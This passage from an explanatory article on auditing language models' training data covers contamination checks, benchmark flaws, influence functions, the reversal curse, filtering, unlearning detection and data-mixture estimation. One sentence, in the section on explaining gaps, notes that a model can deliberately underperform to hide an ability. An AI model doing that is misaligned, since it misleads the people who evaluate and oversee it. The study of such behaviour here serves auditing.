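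Better prompts don't explain where the ability came from, or why, as Willison noted at the time, no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. Willison found a likely answer in the appendix of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. It discloses that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Training on chess data can produce this skill. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on chess positions paired with the best move, and it reached a rating of 1788 against Stockfish.

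The guess about chess data was right, but it has been confirmed only for GPT-4. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model that started the discussion, it remains an inference by Adam Karvonen, who has trained small language models on chess. Writing as karvonenadam, he called it a guess. The disclosure gives no quantities, and a comment under Rauno's post that chess makes up perhaps 1–4% of OpenAI's documents cites no source. The 1800 cutoff does little to explain gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's playing strength of about 1800, because the cutoff applies to GPT-4's data and players in such a collection would average well above it.

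Weak chess play was a bad guide to a model's training data, although strong play was a fairly good one. Someone who saw GPT-4 make illegal moves in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had not trained it on many chess games, or that post-training had erased what it learned. In fact, OpenAI had trained it on a selected collection of games, and later results with GPT-4o showed how much of a model's chess ability a chat prompt can hide.

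### Were the answers in the data?

When a model is unusually strong on a public benchmark, the first thing to check is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Benchmark questions stay the same for years and people copy them across the web, whereas chess games soon reach positions that appear in no recorded game.

Every model's training data include little or nothing published after a certain date, called the data cutoff. One way to check for contamination is to compare the model's results on questions published before the cutoff with its results on similar questions published afterwards. A sharp fall suggests contamination, unless the newer questions are harder, so the auditor also needs results from other models. If all the models' scores fall by the same amount, the newer questions are probably harder. The stated cutoff may also apply only to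 pretraining, and post-training data can be newer.

Another check is to show the model the opening of a benchmark question and see whether it produces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba with unusually high scores in mathematics. The table gives the share of questions that two models of similar size completed word for word when shown the first 60% of each.

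| Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a US school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (a harder competition) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets appeared after Alibaba released the model. From the same partial questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500, against 2.4% for Llama. Reasoning is a very hard way to explain that result, since the missing part of a question usually contains information needed to solve it. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%.

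The comparison with newer questions matters because a model can guess some endings without having seen the questions. When Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 questions from AIME 2024 and 5 of the 30 from AIME 2025, which it could not have seen. Llama completed 4 from 2024 and 3 from 2025. An auditor who tested only Qwen, and only on AIME 2025, might have mistaken those five completions for evidence of contamination. Llama's nearly equal results show that the 2025 questions were not much harder to complete, so Qwen's drop from 17 to 5 needs another explanation.

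The claim that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 questions or close copies of them is about as secure as a black-box finding can be, though Alibaba has not confirmed it. Close copies can't be ruled out, because experiments on deleted passages have shown that a model can complete a text exactly after training on near-copies of it.

Wu and colleagues also tried to explain other researchers' finding that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama gained little or nothing. Either the training was bringing out memorised answers, or Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped. To find out which, they generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, and Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination explained the gains on MATH-500.

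This is weaker evidence than the completions. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new, and much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from Qwen adapting to the format of the prompt. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B, and none in Llama or OLMo. But the paper lists Minerva Math among the benchmarks where random rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math's performance most, and Wu and colleagues had found that the model, given the first 60% of each question, could complete only one of that benchmark's 272 questions. Either the model had memorised the answers without the wording of the questions, or random rewards also help for some other reason.

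Contamination explained only part of Qwen's strength. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on the new arithmetic problems than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, but Llama did not. An auditor who finds contamination should therefore measure the residual again on clean questions before dismissing the strength.

### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is just as much a problem for frontier models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks taken from real bug fixes in open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

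OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name, and rejected other correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention.

These flaws help detect contamination, because a model is very unlikely to pass such a task without inside information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a correct guess that Django, the project in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. A score much above 84% would therefore be hard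 to explain by skill alone, and the best score when OpenAI published its findings was already 80.9%.

OpenAI also looked for memorised solutions directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to draw them out of another model. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude quoted a comment in the code word for word, and Gemini gave the details of a fix when the prompt identified the task only by its ID. Since GPT-5 had the solutions in front of it, it could have given them away, and OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. It did not publish the number of contaminated tasks or a false positive rate. The nearest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, on which the same method found fewer and milder cases and no complete fix. (SWE-bench Pro has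 problems of its own. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.)

The fixes are part of the projects' public history on GitHub, and release notes describe many of them. Even the task ID consists of the project's name and the number of the code change. An auditor can therefore infer that all three developers trained on material from these projects, which was already expected, but not that any of them trained on the benchmark or meant to raise their scores on it.

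### Practice at the kind of task

A developer can also raise a benchmark score without using the test questions. It might add exercises in the same format to the pretraining data, or try several data mixtures and keep the one that does best on the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

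They tested 56 open base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, about when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

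Here *C* is the amount of computation used in pretraining, *c* is the amount at which models start to do better than chance, α is how quickly they improve after that, and *r* is the score from random guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same *C*. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice questions. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare the models for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero.

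To check that practice alone could create such a gap, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the larger models from the older group and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Further practice for both the copies and the originals reduced each gap to 0.6 points.

Changing the question format gave the clearest sign of what the newer models had learned. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method does not show the model the options, but takes the one it gives the highest probability as its answer. Scored this way, newer models led by only 0.1 and 1.2 points. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the leads grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. The reverse change on MMLU cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points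 to 0.8. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not know much more.

An auditor with a model's weights can copy this design by fine-tuning the audited model and its comparison models on the same data and measuring the residual again. With black-box access, the auditor can change the format or put worked examples in the prompt, which is roughly what Dynomight did for GPT-4o. If the strength disappears, practice is the best explanation. The MMLU result is easier to interpret than the GSM8K result, because 600,000 mathematics problems teach a good deal of mathematics as well as the format. Both practice sets were tiny compared with pretraining data, which now runs to trillions of tokens. The MMLU set had 30 million, so a very small part of a model's data can give it a striking advantage.

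### Recall and reasoning

If a strength persists with new questions, new formats and equal practice, the developer probably trained the model on a lot of relevant material. How precisely an auditor can identify that material depends on whether the task requires recalling facts or working something out. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied this difference by tracing answers back to training documents.

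Deleting documents and retraining the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions, is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect of each one with an influence function:

influence of document *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

∇*L*(*x*) describes how the model's error on the document changes with each weight, and so how training on the document would move the weights. *H* describes the curvature of the training error, and its inverse adjusts for how freely the weights can move in each direction. ∇*f* describes how the log-probability of the answer changes with the weights. A high positive result means the document made the answer more probable. *H* is much too large to compute exactly, so the method approximates it. In a separate check on fine-tuning data, retraining without the documents it ranked as influential lowered accuracy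 much more than retraining without random ones.

Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million passages from the pretraining data by influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems. Then they looked for the answers in the 500 most influential passages. For the smaller model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematics problems. For the larger one, the figures were 30% and zero.

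For 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, a search of part of the training data found answers to individual steps, but in passages that were not among the most influential. The influential passages often contained the method instead. For problems about the slope of a line, they included general formulas and a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points. Passages that were influential for one slope problem also tended to be influential for the others, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly depended on separate sets of documents.

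A recalled fact therefore narrows down the possible sources much more than a solved problem does. If a model can state when the Beinecke Library opened (one of the questions in the study), some document in its data almost certainly gave the date, and few documents may do so. But it could have learned to calculate a slope from any of countless textbooks, forums and programs. Even a fact rarely identifies a single document, and the influential passages that contained an answer in the study were sometimes in Spanish or Portuguese. An auditor who wants to show that a developer used a particular source should look for obscure facts that appear only there.

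Chess is an exception among skills because game records have a distinctive format and few other texts teach a model to continue them. People could therefore guess correctly what kind of data the model was trained on, although they could not have named the specific collection.

The study covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data, and the problems were easy. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the influential passages were so clearly relevant, and it would be a strange way to learn simple subtraction.

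### Transfer from another skill

The same rankings offer some evidence that skills carry over from one field to another. Passages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were ten times as common among the most influential passages for the mathematics problems as in the training data overall. Passages from other sources of code were about twice as common. A developer may therefore improve a model's mathematics by adding only code to its training data. However, code was also overrepresented among the passages that made the answers less probable, so adding more will not always help.

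Properly testing whether training on code improves a model's mathematics requires retraining the model without the code. An outsider who cannot do this can compare residuals across many models. If code is the source of unusual strength in mathematics, models that are unusually good at programming should tend to be unusually good at mathematics too. In Epoch AI's results, most generations of Claude were instead above their general level in software and below it in mathematics. Transfer from code may still have improved every model's mathematics, because all the major developers train on a lot of code. That improvement would then be part of general ability and would not explain why one model stands out.

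## Explaining an unusual gap

A model that can do something must have acquired the ability somehow, usually from its training data. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the auditor may have asked for it in the wrong way. One success is therefore stronger evidence than one failure, and Calderon and colleagues built this difference into their separate tests of storage and recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model passed either of two storage tests, but as known only if it answered all four recall questions.

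Missing facts cause only a small share of a leading model's errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts in that study, but without reasoning they could not recall 26–34% of them, so roughly one in ten of the facts such a model gets wrong is missing altogether. Even with reasoning, more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors concerned facts it had stored. Small models' errors are more often due to missing facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) lacked 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest (27 billion), though the cause may be the model's size rather than its training data.

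Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer left a subject out of the training data. If the auditor is right, the model might answer 2% of obscure questions on the subject correctly, by luck. If the auditor is wrong, it might answer 70% correctly. A correct answer is then 35 times as likely if the subject was in the data (70% divided by 2%), while a wrong answer is only about 3 times as likely if it was left out (98% divided by 30%). Asking more questions helps less than these ratios would imply, because a single cause, such as a policy of not discussing the subject, can produce every failure. A developer can also train a model to conceal an ability, and a model can deliberately underperform, so no number of failures proves that an ability is absent.

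Before drawing any conclusion about the data, the auditor should therefore rule out the causes that leave the ability intact.

### Refusals

Developers use post-training to make models decline some requests. If a scoring program marks every refusal as a wrong answer, the model will appear ignorant of whatever it declines to discuss. Calderon and colleagues had their grader put unattempted answers in a separate category and left them out of the scores. That made little difference with facts from Wikipedia, but it could completely change the result on subjects the developer restricts. An auditor should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

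Refusals usually depend on the subject of a question, not its difficulty. A model that declines both a beginner's question and an expert's, while answering hard questions in neighbouring fields, is probably following a policy. Vague or evasive answers are harder to classify. If the service returns token probabilities, the auditor can check the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If that probability is nearly normal even when the model refuses or answers wrongly, this is good evidence that the model has the knowledge. The refusal itself is evidence about post-training, but provides almost none about the pretraining data.

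### The form of the question

A model can also recall a fact in one question format but not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of two Olmo 3 models. Each fact was tested in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model kept a single record of each fact, then once it could recall the fact in one format, it should have been able to recall it in any other format it had learned to handle. In about half of cases (48% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger), it could not yet do so. Facts a model had learned to produce freely generally carried over to formats in which it only had to choose an answer, but the reverse was not true.

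Elhelo and colleagues also looked inside four other open models and found small sets of components, with each set supporting one fact in one format. In one model, they switched off the set for a country's official language in a given format. Performance on that fact fell by 29% to 89% in that format, depending on which format it was, but by no more than 8% in other formats.

Rewording a question matters much less. Calderon and colleagues compared wording close to Wikipedia's with more natural wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. To check whether a gap is real, an auditor should therefore change the format, supply context or allow reasoning, rather than only paraphrasing the question.

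### The reversal curse

One gap that depends on the form of the question does reveal something about the training data. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it as a failure to answer with the inverse of a relation the model has learned, such as "child of" when it has learned "parent of". Swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse, since "whales are mammals" doesn't imply that all mammals are whales.

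The gap arises because most language models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. A sentence that names the band first trains the model to produce the club from the band, but not the reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training in only one direction does not make the right answer more likely than the wrong ones in the other direction. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models that had seen facts in both orders answered almost equally well in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several training methods and found that a model could name something in reverse only if training had required it to predict that thing. If a model can name the club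 from the band but not the band from the club, its training data probably named the band first.

The reversal curse is smaller in current models but has not gone away. Calderon and colleagues called a question "direct" if its answer came second in the Wikipedia passage and "reverse" if its answer came first. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Of the 13 models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such gap. The gap disappeared in all of them with multiple-choice questions, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. Reasoning cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. An auditor using the reversal curse as evidence should therefore switch reasoning off and ask questions without listing possible answers.

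Token probabilities make it easier to see in which direction a model knows a relationship better. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) found that four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could rarely name a child when given the parent. They then gave the models 64 possible children for each parent and measured how probable the parent's name was after each child's. The combined scores ranked a correct child first for 88% of parents when the other names were random. Measuring the probability of the child's name after the parent's did so for at most 75%, even with a correction for common names. Most of these children had Wikipedia articles. When the parent was notable instead, the better direction reversed. This makes sense if articles about famous people mention their relatives in passing, and it means that the stronger direction is a clue to whom the training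 documents were about.

In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea using relations that hold in both directions, such as being siblings or sharing a border. They counted how often each name occurs in Dolma, the corpus associated with the open OLMo models. One OLMo model agreed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. In general, the models recognised a fact more often when the statement began with the more common name. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference.

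To test whether such a difference could be chance, He and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores facts that the model gets right both ways or wrong both ways:

χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the number of facts recognised only in the forward direction and *b* is the number recognised only in the backward direction. If *a* is 150 and *b* is 90, χ² is 60²/240 = 15. A value at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 tests.

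Calderon and colleagues found no gap with multiple choice, whereas He and colleagues found one with yes-or-no questions. The paired names in the OLMo study were much more unequal in frequency, with one occurring at least 100,000 times and the other sometimes under 1,000, which may explain the difference. He and colleagues suggest using such gaps to study closed corpora, but almost any large corpus will mention Diego Maradona more than Raul, so most of these gaps can't distinguish one corpus from another. The useful facts are those that different sources state in opposite orders. If a trade catalogue always lists the part number before the product, and other sources do the opposite, a model that can name the product from the number but not the reverse has probably learned from the catalogue or something like it.

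### Architecture and tokenizer

A model's design also affects whether it has a reversal gap, so the absence of a gap doesn't prove that the model saw its facts in both orders. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, which makes them less prone to the reversal curse but not immune to it. When Seo and Lim trained small models of this type without any parent-to-child answers, the models named a correct child less than 3% of the time.

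The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can also make a task hard. A model usually receives a common word as one or two tokens rather than a string of letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly. The auditor can put spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token, and see whether the gap closes. But the tokenizer does not explain every difficulty with spelling. GPT-4 was far better at using the first letters of words than the second letters, although the tokenizer hides both. If a gap comes from the model's design, it should also appear in other models with the same design, and even on material that must have been common in the training data.

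### Missing and filtered data

If a model doesn't refuse, but fails in every format, with and without reasoning, the material was probably absent from its data or too rare for it to learn. The developer may never have collected it, or may have filtered it out on purpose. Several leading developers have said they filter harmful content from pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that none has said precisely what it removed or how.

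O'Brien and colleagues produced a gap of this kind deliberately, so its cause is known. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on data filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology, which is research that could be used for harm as well as good. The strictest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version used a classifier to restore some of those documents.

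O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark of background knowledge on the subject. A model can do well on it without that knowledge, since always choosing the longest of the four options gives a score of 46%. They therefore removed 405 of the 1,273 questions, which three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second test, they did not show the model the options together, and took as its answer the option to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

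| Test | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% | 25% |
| Filtered subject, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5–57.9% | – |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they could not compare the options, but scored about ten points above chance when they could, probably by eliminating unlikely answers. If a model succeeds only in multiple choice, an auditor should therefore check that the questions are not guessable before concluding that the model has hidden knowledge.

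Filtering might also have removed examples of multiple-choice tests, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model the same extra practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, excluding any material on the filtered subject. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the same method to remove the advantage of newer models. Here, both models improved by about 2 points and the gap between them barely changed, from 9.7 to 9.8 points, so it came from the filtered model's ignorance of the subject.

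An outside auditor would find this gap much harder to detect, because they would have no otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison. They would have to predict the score from the model's general ability. If comparable models' residuals had a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the Icelandic example, a fall of 6 to 9 points would look ordinary. The fall was small partly because the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so a stronger model's score could fall further.

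A narrow gap around a sensitive subject, with normal scores on neighbouring subjects, makes it more likely that the developer filtered the training data. But even a clear gap does not show this, because a model that never saw a document is the same whether the developer deleted the document or never had it. Only the developer's records can show which happened.

### Unlearning

A developer can also try to remove knowledge after training, which is much cheaper than filtering the data and retraining. This is called unlearning, and it usually means training the model further to make it worse at chosen material while preserving the rest. The knowledge often survives in some form. Hong, Yu and colleagues argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that behavioural tests alone can miss what remains in the weights.

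O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject. Two of their tests distinguished missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. In the first, they gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models could then answer well, because they had lacked only the information, but the circuit-broken models still did poorly. In the second, they trained the models further on unrelated Wikipedia articles, which soon undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A model can't learn a specialised subject from unrelated articles, so a quick recovery means it already had the knowledge.

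Without the weights, an auditor has to look for traces of unlearning in the outputs. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish models that had undergone unlearning from the originals. It was over 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the removed material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The classifier worked best on the model's internal activations just before it chooses a token, which few commercial services reveal. With text alone, accuracy depended heavily on the model and the unlearning method. Papernotes' summary of the study, also titled *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, gives figures for a method that rewrites the model's internal representations. On unrelated questions, the classifier was right 96% of the time with a 34-billion-parameter model, but only 54% with a 7-billion-parameter one, where guessing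 gives 50%. A cruder method that pushes the model away from its original answers was detectable from text 99–100% of the time, even in the smaller model.

Even with 90% accuracy, a classifier can provide weak evidence in an audit if few models have undergone unlearning. If its error rate is the same for models with and without unlearning, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 9 (90% divided by 10%). If one model in 20 has undergone unlearning, a positive result raises the probability for a given model only from 5% to 32%. The auditor would also need to know how often the classifier flags models fine-tuned for ordinary reasons.

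Finding out what the developer removed is harder still. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) built 258 models using different unlearning settings. In the main test, described in full in *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), each model had unlearned the answer to one of five questions, and the task was to identify which one. Given the model's answers to all five, GPT-4 chose correctly 22.5% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. Using token probabilities raised this to at most 22.7%.

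With access to the weights, the researchers could calculate how strongly each question would push the model to change if training continued. This raised the figure to between 35% and 41%. It reached 99% when they compared the push on the adapter, a small set of added weights that produced the unlearning, with the push on the rest of the model. An auditor could not make that comparison if the developer had merged the adapter into the other weights before release, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to a real audit.

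Larger removals are easier to identify. *ForgetMark* (2026) reports that erasing a small set of answers lowers their probability clearly enough for a developer to use the drop as a mark of ownership. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared eight unlearning methods and found that token probabilities were generally consistent with the models' answers. Checking these probabilities helps distinguish unlearning from refusal, since a model that declines to answer may still give the right answer a nearly normal probability.

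The table lists the signs of each cause and the least access that an auditor needs to check for them.

| Cause | Signs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines easy and hard questions alike on one subject | Text |
| | The right answer has a nearly normal probability | Token probabilities |
| Form of the question | The model succeeds in another format, in the other direction or with reasoning | Text |
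| Architecture or tokenizer | Models of the same design share the gap, even on common material; spacing out letters closes a spelling gap | Text, and some knowledge of the design |
| Material never in the data | The model fails in all formats, but succeeds when given the relevant passage | Text |
| | Training on unrelated text does not restore the ability | Weights |
| Material filtered out | The same signs, in a narrow gap around a sensitive subject | Text; the developer's records to confirm it |
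| Unlearning | A classifier detects traces in answers to unrelated questions | Text for some methods and larger models; otherwise internal activations |
| | Particular answers are much less probable than similar ones | Token probabilities |
| | The ability returns quickly after brief training on unrelated text | Weights |

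## Estimating the make-up of the training data

A model's strengths and gaps may suggest that its developer used chess games or left out a branch of biology, but they don't show what share of the corpus was code, books or Swahili. Estimating those shares is a form of property inference, which infers a fact about a whole training set instead of about one document in it. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how earlier researchers trained many simpler networks on datasets that differed in some property, then trained a second program to recognise that property from a finished network. An auditor can't afford to train hundreds of large language models for comparison, but can get cheaper evidence from the text a model writes, from its tokenizer and, if the developer has published them, from its weights.

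### Sampling the model's own text

When a prompt suggests no subject or style, a base model tends to write the kinds of text it saw most in training. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency to estimate the data mixture. The method needs only black-box access and has four steps.

1. The auditor chooses a list of domains, such as web pages, code and books, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 documents from each domain.
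2. The auditor runs the classifier on other documents whose domain is known, to measure how it confuses the domains. The results form a matrix *C*, in which *C*ᵢⱼ is the average probability the classifier gives to domain *j* when the document really comes from domain *i*.
3. The auditor samples a large amount of text from the model with neutral prompts and runs the classifier on all of it. The average output is a list of apparent shares, **p**.
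4. The auditor finds the mixture **π** that best explains those apparent shares:

**π̂** = the **π** that minimises ‖*C*ᵀ**π** − **p**‖², where no share is negative and the shares add up to 1

For any candidate mixture **π**, *C*ᵀ**π** is the average output the classifier would produce, given its known confusions. The formula gives the mixture whose predicted output is closest to the observed average.

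Suppose there are only two domains, code and prose. The classifier labels 90% of code as code, but it also labels 20% of prose as code. It then labels 41% of the model's sampled text as code. If the true share of code is π, then

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41

which gives π = 0.3. In a sample of 1,000 texts, 300 would be code, of which the classifier would label 270 correctly. It would also mislabel 140 of the 700 prose texts, for a total of 410.

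The correction magnifies errors in the observed share. In this example, one extra percentage point in the observed 41% adds 1.4 points to the answer (1 divided by 0.7). If the domains were C and C++, and the classifier labeled 55% of C++ programs and 45% of C programs as C++, each extra point would add 10 points. Similar domains therefore need either a much better classifier or a much larger sample.

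### How close the estimates come

Luo and colleagues tested the method on open models whose developers have published their data mixtures. They measured the overlap between the estimated and true mixtures, which is 100% minus half the sum of the absolute errors in the individual shares. If the true mixture is 70% web and 30% code, and the estimate is 60% web and 40% code, the errors add up to 20 points and the overlap is 90%.

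With six domains, the overlap was 94–95% for OLMo-1B and two sizes of LLaMA-1, Meta's first LLaMA model, and 79% for Amber. It fell to 62–66% for three models trained on the Pile, which Luo and colleagues divided into 17 domains, and to 30% for the coding model StarCoder, with 87 programming languages as the domains. Adding up the results of membership tests never gave an overlap above 48% with six domains, because the tests' errors accumulate and the tests work better on some kinds of text than others.

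The six-domain scores are less impressive than they look, because most general models have similar recipes. About 80% of LLaMA-1's data came from the web, for example, as did 81% of OLMo-1B's. An auditor who ran no test at all, and simply assumed that every model had LLaMA-1's published mixture, would have done about as well:

| Model | Overlap with LLMSurgeon | Overlap when assuming LLaMA-1's mixture |
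|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94% | 91% |
| OLMo-2 | 89% | 86% |
| OLMo-3 | 86% | 89% |
| Amber | 79% | 81% |

The OLMo-3 result is the fairest test, since Luo and colleagues fixed every detail of the method using earlier OLMo models before trying it on OLMo-3. The estimate for web text was good (75% against a true 77%), but books made up 12.6% of the data and the estimate was 3.4%. Wikipedia made up 0.04% and the estimate was 8.3%. The method can also miss small domains almost entirely. Scientific papers from ArXiv were 2.5% of LLaMA-1's data, but the estimate for the smaller model was 0.07%. The results for StarCoder were close to useless for individual languages. The method found no Java, which was 13% of the data, and put Python at 27% when it was 9%.

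Most of the accuracy comes from the classifier. Correcting for its confusions improved the overlap by only 1 to 4 points over the raw averages.

To test less typical mixtures, Luo and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models on data from seven sources. The overlap was 88% for a mixture dominated by web text, 76% for a balanced one and 50% for one that was 70% books. On the balanced mixture, guessing seven equal shares would have scored higher, at 83%. They attribute the poor result on the book-heavy mixture to the similarity between domains. Whatever the cause, an auditor would hope to detect unusual mixtures like this one.

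The method did better with a single distinctive kind of text. When Luo and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a GPT-2 model's training data with a collection of toxic prompts, the estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. Each was 2 to 3 points too high, but they were in the right order. An auditor could reasonably use such estimates to decide which of several models to examine first.

### What the estimate assumes

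The auditor has to list the domains in advance, and the classifier must assign every text to one of them. If a developer trained on medical records and the list has no such domain, the classifier will spread the model's medical text over the others. The domains also have to be different enough for the classifier to distinguish. C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and Luo and colleagues normally counted the two as one domain. When they counted them separately, the overlap for the smaller LLaMA-1 model dropped from 95% to 42%.

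The method also assumes that text from a domain looks the same in the model's output as in the documents used to train the classifier. If a weak model writes clumsy code that looks like prose, the estimate for code will be too low. Even if this assumption holds, the method measures the mixture of domains in the output, which need not match the mixture in training. Prompts can change the output mixture a lot. With prompts about coding, the overlap for OLMo-1B fell from 94% to 23%, and prompts that asked for explanations had the same effect. Yet explanatory prompts raised the overlap for Amber from 79% to 92%. Neutral prompts were the safest choice across the models tested, but an auditor who doesn't know the true mixture can't tell whether they suit the model under audit.

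Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for sampling from base models in *Data Mixing Agent*. They generated text from five Pythia models and sorted it into 26 subjects, such as science and sports. They judged the resulting shares close enough to those of the Pile, the models' training data, to use when the original data are unavailable. But the Pythia models, like LLaMA-1 and Amber, have published training mixtures. Developers who keep their data secret may choose less conventional mixtures, so the error rates may not apply to their models.

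The error rate for post-trained commercial models is unknown. Luo and colleagues give no results for them and warn that extensive post-training can shift a model's output away from its pretraining mixture. This is a serious problem for an auditor, because a chat model given a neutral prompt will probably respond as an assistant. The classifier then has to label the reply as a web page, a book or something else on its list, and the result may reflect the assistant's style more than the model's pretraining. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe another approach, which combines the mixture in a model's output with formulas for how the training mixture affects the model's error on each domain. They say that methods for inferring mixtures are still significantly limited in accuracy and practicality.

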